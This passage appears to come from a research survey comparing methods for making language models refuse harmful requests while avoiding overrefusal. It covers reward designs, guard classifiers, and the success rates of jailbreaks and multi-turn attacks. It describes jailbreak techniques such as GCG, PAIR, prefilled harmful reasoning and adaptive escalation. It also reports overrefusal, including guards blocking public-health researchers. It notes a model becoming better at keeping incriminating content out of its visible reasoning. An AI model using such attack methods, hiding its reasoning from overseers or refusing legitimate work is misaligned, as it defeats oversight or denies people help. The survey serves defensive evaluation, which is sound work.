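A general ability to reason isn't enough. Wu and colleagues report that reasoning models scored worse than ordinary ones and attribute this to overrefusal, but their figures fit that explanation only for Qwen3-30B. Its reasoning version refused 57.5% of the harmless requests, while its ordinary version refused 38.2%. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused fewer harmless requests than their ordinary counterparts and answered more harmful ones.

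### Rewarding unsafe thoughts and safe answers

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, suspected that reasoning often just leads up to a decision the model would have made anyway. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models. The reasoning usually stayed safe throughout, and when it turned harmful, the answer tended to become more harmful too. In mathematics, by contrast, a model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and go back. Kim and Kumar wanted a model that could do the same with an unsafe reading of a request.

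Their method, SEAR, rewards the reasoning $z$ and the final answer $y$ separately. Let $M$ be the highest harm score that OpenAI's Moderation API, a content classifier, gives a text in any category. On a harmful prompt the rewards are

$$r_h(z)=\min\left(M(z),\,0.3\right),\qquad r_s(y)=1-M(y).$$

The model's reward rises with harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and is higher for a safe answer. On a harmless prompt, the reward is instead the average of two scores, one from a general reward model and one from GPT-5-mini, which checks whether the reply is a refusal.

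Kim and Kumar first applied the sum of $r_h$ and $r_s$ to the whole output. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. This spread to harmless prompts and made the answers there less helpful. When they skipped samples whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, contrary to their aim.

Adding the reward for a sample's reasoning to the reward for its answer can make training favour a less safe answer. In an invented example, sample A gets 0.25 for its reasoning and 0.95 for its answer, while sample B gets 0.02 and 0.99. The sums are 1.20 and 1.01, so training favours all of A, including its less safe answer. With separate rewards, training favours A's reasoning and B's answer.

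The final procedure has five steps:

1. Start from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kim, Kumar and two co-authors had fine-tuned to reason about safety for TARS, their earlier method.
2. Sample eight outputs for each prompt, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. About a tenth of the harmless ones come from OR-Bench.
3. On harmful prompts, compute one GRPO advantage for the reasoning tokens and another for the answer tokens.
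4. Update only on samples whose answer advantage isn't zero.
5. Do this in four separate runs and average the four models' parameters, because competing rewards can make single runs erratic.

The tests covered two single-turn attacks on HarmBench goals, PAIR and GCG. GCG uses the model's own gradients to find a string of text that makes it comply. Kim and Kumar measured compliance with harmless requests on XSTest and two similar sets, Fortress and False-Reject. They combined the average defence rate $d$ and the average compliance rate $c$ into one score, $\sqrt{(d^2+c^2)/2}$.

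SEAR scored 0.930, the highest of the models compared. One of the others was Self-RedTeam, whose defender also reasons before replying. Training with the summed rewards gave 0.910, and rewarding only the answer gave 0.892. The 7-billion-parameter TARS model scored 0.909. This kind of average can hide a gap between the two measures, since 0.930 could mean 93% on both or 100% on one and 85% on the other.

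I think the link to overrefusal is plausible but indirect, because the reward for exploring unsafe readings applies only to harmful prompts. Nothing directly rewards the model for weighing a harmful reading of a harmless request against an innocent one. Kim and Kumar suggest that other kinds of exploration might work better. Their method also produces harmful text by design. In one of their examples, the model plans a blackmail scheme in some detail in its reasoning before declining to help, so a developer would have to hide the reasoning from users.

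### Finding the reply that completes a harmful aim

SEAR deals with one prompt at a time. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, apply the question about consequences to a whole conversation. They look for the closure turn, the first turn at which the model's reply would give the user enough to carry out a harmful aim $g$:

$$t^*=\min\{t:\ \text{history, message and draft reply at turn } t \text{ suffice for } g\}.$$

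If no turn qualifies, $t^*$ is infinite. The draft reply matters because the same message may be safe to answer in general terms but unsafe to answer in detail. In the café owner's case, the model should explain what customers praise, and the closure turn is the first turn where the draft reply contains a review the owner could post.

TurnGate is a separate 4-billion-parameter monitor that reads the conversation and the draft reply, then passes or blocks the reply. It outputs its verdict as a single token, with no written reasoning, but it is trained to judge what the reply would enable.

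The data come from 400 harmful and 400 harmless starting requests about chemistry and cybersecurity. An adaptive attacker pursued each harmful aim against a commercial model, backtracking to try another route whenever it got a refusal or a useless answer. A judge marked the turn at which the information became sufficient, and a second model checked that label and confirmed that the information had not been sufficient one turn earlier. Each request was used for 20 conversations, giving 8,000 attacks and 8,000 harmless dialogues that use similar technical terms.

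Shen and colleagues trained the monitor on these labels, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The monitor gains reward for passing replies before the closure turn and for blocking at that turn. It loses reward for blocking a harmless dialogue, for letting the closing reply through, and for blocking an attack early. In one version, the penalty for blocking at turn $t$, before the closure turn $t^*$, is proportional to $1-t/t^*$. If the closure turn is the fourth, a block at the second receives half the full penalty and a block at the third receives a quarter.

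| Monitor | Harmless dialogues blocked | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at the closure turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, whole conversation and draft | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Trained on whole-dialogue labels | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
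| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

*Results on held-out dialogues, from Shen and colleagues. The GPT-5.2 monitors had no training for this task.*

Labelling the turn clearly helps, since the monitor trained on whole-dialogue labels blocked more than twice as many harmless conversations as the one trained on turn labels. Reinforcement learning then halved the misses with almost no extra false alarms. TurnGate still interrupted one in six harmless dialogues, though Shen and colleagues call its overrefusal low. These dialogues were deliberately hard cases, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. All the trained monitors saw the draft reply, so the comparison doesn't show how much seeing it helps.

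It is less clear that TurnGate has learned what replies enable. It stopped 41% of the attacks before the user had enough information, which suggests that it also reacts to where a conversation seems to be heading. It also does worse on a subject it wasn't trained on. On the same chemistry test set, a version trained on chemistry blocked 2.6% of harmless dialogues and missed 11.8% of attacks, while one trained on cybersecurity blocked 26.1% and missed 41.2%. The cybersecurity version still did better than untrained monitors, which Shen and colleagues take as evidence that the skill isn't tied to one subject. The drop could mean that it relies on familiar vocabulary, or just that it doesn't know enough chemistry to judge when information is sufficient.

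The correct label also depends on the user's aim, which the monitor has no access to. It therefore can't distinguish an honest café owner from a dishonest one who sends the same messages. The dataset doesn't include this case, because its harmless dialogues start from different requests than its harmful ones.

TurnGate held the attack success rate to 26% in the first round of five attempts against a live attacker that could retry after a block. After five rounds, the rate was just under 68%, compared with about 77% for a method that has a language model write down the user's intention and then judge it.

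### Partial help as an alternative to refusing

TurnGate can only pass a reply or replace it with a refusal. In OpenAI's work on safe completions, Yuan and colleagues train the model to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. The reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, and the helpfulness score counts indirect help, such as a safer way to reach the user's goal, as well as doing what the user asked.

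OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. Under the old policy, the model refused requests that sought or closely resembled advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the reply would make harm materially easier, so the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work. If the user has stated a harmful intention, though, the model should refuse to give even general information.

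Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, then tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, its average helpfulness was more than one point higher on a four-point scale. Part of that gain is due to the scale giving bare refusals the lowest mark.

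Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy provide a better check. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%.

Failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, a reasoning model graded 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training, but the controlled pair showed a shift in the same direction.

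Partial help has a weakness in long conversations, because a user can collect several acceptable answers that add up to an unacceptable one. The main experiments did not include a multi-turn attacker. OpenAI has since trained ChatGPT to take earlier signs of danger into account, and reported a 16% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about harming others. OpenAI also gives the model short notes on serious safety concerns from previous conversations. With these notes, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

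OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further progress on both errors. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models and was also more helpful on legitimate ones. It did better than earlier models against adaptive multi-turn attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training, in a test that the model fails if any one of $n$ attempts succeeds. These results are the most relevant to the view as a whole, but OpenAI also used new adversarial training methods for Astra, so the improvement can't all be attributed to safe completions.

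### Whether a persuasive user can steer the reasoning

A model writes its answer in the light of its own reasoning, so a user who can influence the reasoning may get the answer as well. Kim and Kumar tested an extreme version of this. They had a model without refusals write several sentences of harmful reasoning, put these at the start of the tested model's reasoning, and let it continue. The figures are average safety scores for the final answers, where 1 is safest:

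| Model | ClearHarm | Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.610 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.752 | 0.659 |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Summed rewards | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| SEAR | 0.901 | 0.815 |

Training provided reliable protection, which using a much larger model did not. But most of the improvement came without any reward for reasoning about harm, and separating the rewards added less than two points.

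Users of a chat service can't normally write the model's reasoning for it, so they have to rely on persuasion. Wu and colleagues tested models on harmful requests that an attack called PAP had rewritten to be more persuasive. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 37.3% of them after training without reasoning and 35.3% after training to reason about consequences, a difference well within the margin of error. Mistral-7B complied with 31.2% without reasoning and 23.0% with it. Under another attack, which adds misleading text before the request, the versions that reasoned complied more often. The evidence that reasoning reduces overrefusal is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protects against persuasion.

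ShallowDefend, a defender from Ma, Liu and colleagues that assesses intent, is the closest test on whole dialogues. It did much worse against human testers than against automated attacks. Some of its resistance probably also comes from training on dialogues, so even the good results can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

### The cost of reasoning and the judge behind it

Reasoning before each reply takes time and computing power, and Wu and colleagues found that reasoning models spent a large share of their output on it. Using small models can offset some of this. SEAR outscored a TARS model almost five times its size, and Shen and colleagues describe the delay from TurnGate as negligible. They tried monitors of up to 16 billion parameters and saw no clear advantage from the larger ones. But TurnGate needs the complete draft before it can decide, so a chat service couldn't show the reply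 as the model writes it.

Dependence on the judge is harder to avoid. Kim and Kumar used the Moderation API both to reward SEAR and to score the test with planted reasoning, so SEAR may have partly learned what that classifier fails to detect. They measured compliance with a different evaluator, which makes the overrefusal results more trustworthy on this point. Shen and colleagues had a second model check their labels, but they acknowledge that the closure turn depends on what the user already knows (a trained chemist needs fewer pieces than a beginner).

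Visible reasoning can also sway a judge. Wu and colleagues found that the same answers got worse scores when the judge couldn't see the reasoning behind them. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the prompt and the final reply, but the reward then doesn't directly measure whether the model reached a safe answer for a good reason. Developers could read the reasoning themselves, but OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating.

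## The case for not relying on the model's refusals alone

Most of the methods so far leave the final decision about whether to refuse to the chat model. Researchers who favour adding a guard, a separate classifier that also checks the exchange, expect the model to make the wrong decision sometimes, however well it is trained. A persistent attacker needs only one such mistake, but with a guard in place the attacker has to fool both the model and the classifier at the same time.

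### Tests of deployed models

In a commercial chat service, a refusal may come from the model or from a guard added by the provider. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a Safety Index on 1 December that distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's API, the interface through which other programs use the model. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. Its score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on the refusal rate.

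Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own APIs. It runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. This is reasonable because an attacker would face the same conditions, but it means a commercial model can outscore an open one without having better refusal training.

A guard can account for nearly all of a system's refusals. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* gave 19 models the same biology research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same policy code, which suggests that the company's API blocked the prompts rather than the model refusing them.

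Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, come closer to measuring the models' own refusals. They tested 15 commercial models for Cisco without content filters or system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). Single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and adaptive multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. The success rate rose from 2.19% with single messages to 11.16% over several turns for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn rate by almost 45 percentage points.

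Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it gains if customers distrust the models' own refusals. Not all of its results encourage that distrust, since three Amazon models were harder to break over several turns than with single messages, one of them by almost 35 points. An attacker with more turns should do at least as well if nothing else changes, so the gaps between single-turn and multi-turn results probably reflect other differences between the tests too. The multi-turn figures come from only about 97 conversations per model, each containing several attacks.

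Newer models are harder to break, but someone who keeps trying can still expect to succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt, in one turn or several, gets past a model's safeguards. In December 2026, the chance of getting help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% for Astra and 6.2% for Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would get past the chemical weapons safeguards at least once about 25% of the time with Astra and 69% of the time with Neon.

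How often attacks succeed also depends on who is attacking. In Gray Swan's public contest in November, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts to break a model succeeded. All of those successes came from 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, who averaged more than 130 each.

Platforms with guards have failed too. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the testers triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, deleted text and suspended accounts, but bypassed them with common techniques. Each platform produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. In July, the research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude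 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Both systems that held combine trained refusals with guards, though the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Developers' own tests show mixed results on whether refusals are improving. In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations and had one of the lowest overrefusal rates of any recent model. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns and rarely refused harmless requests, but it handled single harmful messages somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. The similar multi-turn results may hide some progress, because Anthropic updates those tests to keep up with new kinds of attack.

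OpenAI reports a larger gain for GPT-6 Astra, whose system card appeared on 3 September 2026. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Path to Astra*. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model also improved on both harmful and harmless requests in severe cases where the danger came from the context rather than an explicit request. OpenAI still runs classifiers around Astra and looks for abuse after the fact.

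### How a guard reads an exchange

The simplest guard reads the user's latest message before the model answers. A guard can also read the whole conversation, with each speaker marked, and the model's draft reply. The guard outputs a label or a probability of harm, and the provider sets a threshold above which the system intervenes. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more harmless users.

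The draft reply is useful because attackers can disguise a request more easily than the help they want. The history also helps, because requests like the café owner's last few look innocent without it.

Some guards read the chat model's internal representations instead of its text. OpenAI added such classifiers for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse, and improved how Astra's safeguards use context from other conversations.

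When a guard flags a problem, the provider can block the reply, warn the model, suspend the account or pass the request to a less capable model. Anthropic takes the last approach with Claude Fable 5, passing flagged requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that the two models share the same underlying model, and that only Fable has the classifiers added.

The benefit of a second check depends on how often both checks fail at once. Let $p$ be the chance that the model gives harmful help in response to an attack, and $q$ the chance that the guard misses that help. Harmful help then reaches the user with probability $pq$. If the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse all led to harmful help, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. A hypothetical guard that missed 10% of these failures would reduce the chance to about 16%. But attacks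 that get past the model may also be more likely to get past the guard. If the guard missed 60% of the model's failures, the chance over 20 attempts would be about 65%.

Adding a guard increases the share of harmless messages turned away, because its error rate roughly adds to the model's. If the model wrongly refuses 1% of harmless messages and the guard wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, together they turn away almost 2%. Over 20 turns, about a third of harmless conversations would be interrupted at least once, compared with 18% for the model alone.

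### Retraining the guard while the model stays the same

When a new kind of attack appears, a developer who retrains the chat model has to check that it still writes, reasons and codes as well as before. A guard has one narrow task and is usually much smaller, so the developer can update it sooner and use the same guard with several models. Some guards don't need retraining for every change. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes open models that classify content against a written policy, which the operator supplies and can edit to change the rules.

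Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, train a guard against an attacker that keeps expanding its list of strategies for disguising a request. The attacker collects new strategies from public sources, recombines old ones and revises those that fail. A strategy joins the list only if it differs enough from the existing ones and succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small open model. The list grew from 50 strategies to 200. When an attempt fails, the attacker uses the feedback to choose what to try next, and it can combine up to three strategies.

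The guard started as Qwen3Guard, an open classifier with 8 billion parameters, and trained for 20 rounds. In each round, the attacker disguised harmful and harmless prompts so that the current guard would mislabel them. The guard then learned the correct labels for both the disguised prompts and the originals. Each round used 500 examples, 450 of them harmless, so all 20 rounds needed only 10,000.

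Qi and colleagues measured unsafe recall, the share of harmful prompts that a guard labels unsafe, and averaged it over nine benchmarks:

| Guard | Average unsafe recall |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard before this training | 84.7% |
| Trained on stored attacks | 89.6% |
| Trained against an attacker with a fixed list of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| Trained against an attacker with a fixed list of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
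| Trained against a growing list, without feedback from the guard | 91.7% |
| DARWIN's full method | 95.0% |

*All the trained versions used the same number of examples and the same budget.*

The guard trained on stored attacks had seen equally advanced disguises, because those attacks came from the final attacker with all 200 strategies. Aiming new attacks at the current guard still raised recall by about three points, and letting the list of strategies grow during training added another two and a half. Together, these changes cut the share of harmful prompts missed from 10.4% to 5.0%. When tested on kinds of attack left out of training, the guard let through 54% at an early stage and 26% at the end. With a fixed list of 50 strategies, it let through 49%.

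These recall figures come from prepared prompts, and an attacker who can retry is a much harder test. Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of HarmBench's prompts as written. But DARWIN's attacker, allowed up to 60 attempts per goal, got a disguised version of 99.7% of goals past the same guard, after fewer than three attempts on average. Qi and colleagues found that later versions of their own guard resisted earlier attackers better, but acknowledge that new attacks still expose weaknesses.

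Two commercial chat models resisted this attacker better than Qwen3Guard did, but it still succeeded on 93.7% of HarmBench goals against GPT-5.5, using about 18 attempts per goal on average, and 78.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, using about 28. Against the co-trained MAGIC defenders, it succeeded on 97% to 100% of goals.

DARWIN's guard needed harmless training examples to avoid blocking harmless requests. It let through nearly all of the questions in six ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests, which few guards would block, as well as 97.6% of XSTest's safe prompts and 80.0% of a harder set of harmless requests from JailbreakBench. When Qi and colleagues stopped disguising the harmless training prompts, the pass rate on the harder set fell to 59.0%. When they removed harmless prompts from training, it fell to 25.0%, although the guard then caught more harmful prompts. If only harmful requests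 are disguised in training, the guard evidently learns to treat disguise itself as a sign of harm.

### What a guard changed in medical conversations

DARWIN's guard judges one prompt at a time. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) tested a guard on conversations, using 466 questions that a patient might ask. After the opening question, an attacker model sent three follow-ups and could choose its tactic after reading each reply. The models had no system prompt. A judge that saw only the current message and reply scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

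The guard was GPT-4.1-mini, instructed to look for the intent behind a message. It read the conversation so far and sorted the latest message into one of five kinds of medical risk or marked it as harmless. If it detected a risk, the system prefixed the user's message with a tag containing the name of the risk and instructions for how the chat model should behave.

| Chat model and attack | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
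|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, follow-ups written in advance | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, adaptive attacker | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with guard, adaptive attacker | 17.2% | 46.1% | 29.0% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, adaptive attacker | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

*Share of replies scored as unsafe, from Sheoran and Hao.*

The guard cut unsafe replies at the fourth turn by 52 points, even though it identified the right category of risk less than half the time at that turn. It rarely labeled an attack as harmless, and even a tag with the wrong category made the chat model more cautious. Most of the unsafe replies weren't extreme. Without the guard, 38 of the fourth-turn replies (about 8%) received the worst score.

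The guard could lead the chat model to refuse many harmless requests. It raised a false alarm on 45 of 100 safe prompts from XSTest. Claude Sonnet did the same job with 16 false alarms and missed 0.86% of harmful prompts, compared with the guard's 5.4%, but Sheoran and Hao did not use it in the experiment that measured the reduction in harm. Because the guard tags prompts instead of blocking them, the chat model might have answered many of the wrongly tagged questions anyway. The experiment did not measure how often this happened, or how often the guard raised false alarms in longer harmless conversations.

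### The reply from those who train the model

In this experiment, the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the most relevant to improving the model itself. Its unsafe rate started about as high as GPT-4.1-mini's and, without a guard, ended at 4.1%, well below the guarded model's 26.6%. The share of its replies that explicitly named the manipulation rose from 0.9% at the first turn to 38.8% at the fourth. So pressure over several turns can make a trained model more careful.

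The attacker was weak, though. About half of its first follow-ups to GPT-4.1-mini just restated the request. When Claude wrote the attacks, Sonnet's unsafe rate at the second turn was 49.4% instead of 28.3%. Later turns don't allow a fair comparison, because the Claude attacker increasingly refused to write attacks and the system passed those refusals to the defender as if they were user messages.

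The strongest complaint about guards is that they interrupt people with honest reasons to ask. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, but the interruptions fell heavily on a few subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one independent tester saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, and that the model refused about 35% of tasks in a test of long tasks. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, writes that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The same article reports that Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on biological weapons within five turns, so a system that blocks experts can still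 fail to stop attackers.

Providers can correct some of this quickly. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The affected questions included everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Being able to update guards this quickly is a reason to use them, though such a large reduction also shows that the earlier version had interrupted many people.

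False alarms are hard to avoid when attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it flags 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about nine alarms in ten are false.

Guards can also miss harm that an attacker spreads over several turns, even if they read the whole conversation. STREAM's moderator missed some attacks by X-Teaming, and TurnGate missed some by attackers who could retry. A guard can't judge a user's honesty from the messages alone, though the provider could give it other data, such as the account's history.

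Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run it without the guard. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* examines five kinds of safeguard, of which monitoring and access control depend on the provider's continued control of the system. Trained refusals remain in the released weights, but someone who has the weights can remove the refusals, as researchers did to make the comparison model for TRACE. GovAI's other model-level measure is to filter dangerous material out of the data before training, so that the released model has less harmful knowledge.

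## Whether robustness carries over to new escalation strategies

Developers can train a model or a guard only on attacks they know about, but it will face others after release. Transfer is the extent to which robustness learned in training holds against these unfamiliar attacks. The published results on transfer are weaker than they look when one considers what was new about the attacks in each test.

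### What can be new about an attack

A test can differ from training in several ways. It can change the harmful goal but keep the kind of attack, as when a defender trained on requests about fraud is tested on requests about weapons. It can keep the goal but change the wording. It can use a single-turn attack method that was absent from training, such as a program that keeps rewriting one message until the defender complies. Or it can use a new escalation strategy, where the conversation leads up to the harmful request in a way that did not appear in training.

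| What is new | Defender and test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals | Qwen3.6-35B, split requests with goals from WildJailbreak | 15.4% → 7.3% |
| Wording | Qwen2.5-7B, DAN prompts | 32.7% → 0.6% |
| Single-turn method | Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR | 44.4% → 17.8% |
| Escalation strategy | Qwen2.5-7B, X-Teaming | 94.9% → 79.1% |

*The top row comes from *Reflections and Fragments* and the others from *DACE*.*

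Most reported gains are on new goals, wordings and single-turn attack methods. The main results for Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and DACE, for example, come from fixed collections of single prompts, which mostly test new wordings.

Claims that a test is "unseen" need checking. *Reflections and Fragments* presents the benchmark AdvBench as a test outside the training distribution, but according to its appendix, 475 of AdvBench's 520 goals were in the training set. The WildJailbreak goals in the table did not overlap with the training set.

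### Three co-trained defenders against X-Teaming

The clearest comparison across kinds of transfer uses Qwen2.5-7B and three defenders trained from it. Wen and colleagues tested the original model, Self-RedTeam's released defender and their own MAGIC defender. In November 2026, *DACE* added results for the third defender using the same protocol.

All four models were tested against X-Teaming and five single-turn methods that the developers had not used in training. The single-turn methods were GCG, PAIR, TAP (which searches a tree of rewrites), AutoDAN (which evolves prompts over many generations), and AutoDAN-Turbo (which discovers its own strategies).

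| Model | X-Teaming: goals reached | X-Teaming: strategies that worked | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.9% | 50.7% | 43.9% | 44.4% | 63.8% | 47.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 89.9% | 50.4% | 22.5% | 31.9% | 40.0% | 30.3% | 66.9% |
| MAGIC | 85.4% | 43.0% | 11.3% | 25.3% | 35.6% | 24.4% | 54.7% |
| DACE | 79.1% | 37.5% | 10.3% | 17.8% | 33.4% | 22.2% | 42.8% |

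*Attack success rates on HarmBench goals. *DACE* reprints the first three rows from Wen and colleagues and did not run those models again.*

Averaged over the five single-turn methods, the attack success rate fell from 55% to 38% with Self-RedTeam, 30% with MAGIC and 25% with DACE. Even against the best of these three defenders, X-Teaming succeeded on almost four goals in five.

The scoring accounts for part of this. X-Teaming tries ten strategies for each goal and counts the goal as reached if any one of them works. This is a fair model of a persistent attacker, but a strict test. If strategies succeeded independently, a defender would have to hold each one to a success rate of about 2% to keep the overall rate at 20%. Progress is also hard to see when the attack success rate starts at 94.9%. The original model withstood all ten strategies for only 8 of the 158 goals, and the DACE defender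 did so for 33. This fourfold improvement looks small in the overall success rate.

The share of individual strategies that worked is easier to compare with the single-turn results because it starts at 51%, close to the single-turn average of 55%. DACE cut this share by about a quarter and the single-turn average by more than half. Self-RedTeam hardly changed the share. The gap between single-turn and multi-turn transfer therefore remains after allowing for the scoring, though for DACE it is narrower than the headline rates suggest.

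Dividing the second X-Teaming column by the first gives the average number of strategies, out of ten, that worked on the goals X-Teaming reached. This is about 5.3 for the original model, 5.6 for Self-RedTeam, 5.0 for MAGIC and 4.7 for DACE. If training had made every conversation harder to exploit, these averages should have dropped a good deal. Instead, the defenders resisted all ten strategies on some additional goals and stayed nearly as easy to break on the rest. This would fit defenders that learned to recognise certain subjects better than escalation.

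Liu and colleagues ran their own tests of Self-RedTeam, with a different starting rate, and found a similar gap on the 7-billion-parameter model. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 88% to 80%, PAIR's from 30.5% to 18.5% and AutoDAN's from 55.5% to 33.6%. The 14-billion-parameter model also improved less against X-Teaming (76% to 66%) than against the single-turn methods. On the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, X-Teaming's success rate instead fell more (88% to 62%) than AutoDAN's (51.8% to 45.2%).

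These defenders may also have trained on prompts similar to those the single-turn methods produce. *DACE* attributes its largest gains to this similarity, since AutoDAN-Turbo, TAP and PAIR combine techniques much as its own attacker did late in training. DACE trains only on rewrites of a single message, so the paper treats X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, as a clean test of transfer. It concludes that single-turn co-training narrows the multi-turn gap without closing it. It reports no X-Teaming result for its other two models, although its single-turn gains were even larger on them. On Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, PAIR's success rate fell from 37.2% to 7.2%.

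TRACE, also trained only on single requests, averaged 28.98% across seven multi-turn attacks in tests by Li and colleagues. That figure can't be compared with DACE's 79.1% because the models, attacks and budgets all differed.

The attack budget alone can greatly change a result. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one multi-turn attack may have a higher success rate than another because it gets more turns, or more fresh starts with new strategies. It compares five attacks using the same number of turns, retries and strategies for each. *MultiBreak* gives X-Teaming a single attempt per goal, a far smaller budget than X-Teaming's developers allowed. Nobody seems to have run TRACE and the co-trained defenders against the same attacker with the same budget.

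### Holding out a whole strategy

A more direct test is to train a defender on some multi-turn strategies and attack it with others. *TRACE: Trajectory Aware Reasoning for Multi-Turn Adversarial Conversation Evaluation* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. Its method has the same name as Li and colleagues' method but works quite differently.

Before each reply, the defender lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation, choosing from 11 kinds. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading of the user's intent and the best case for a harmful one, and scores both. It uses these to assign a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers fully, answers cautiously or declines. Weighing two readings comes from intelligence analysis, where analysts use it to avoid settling on a conclusion too early.

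For training, Miah and colleagues generated 4,000 attack conversations with five multi-turn attacks. They added 2,400 ordinary dialogues and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. They then tested the defender on 120 goals kept out of training, using the same five attacks and two new ones, FITD and AMA.

The same tests covered defences from other teams, including three trained chat models. X-Guard was trained on X-Teaming's conversations, and Red-Queen-Guard on multi-turn attacks by the team behind RedQueen. STAIR was trained to reason about the safety of single prompts.

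| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | X-Guard | Red-Queen-Guard | STAIR | Miah and colleagues' defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 58.3%† | 30.8% | 44.2% | 20.8%† |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 28.3% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 14.2%† |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 10.0% | 4.2%† |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 79.2% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 21.7%† |
| ICON | 86.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 1.7%† |
| FITD | 80.8% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
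| AMA | 48.3% | 23.3% | 28.3% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
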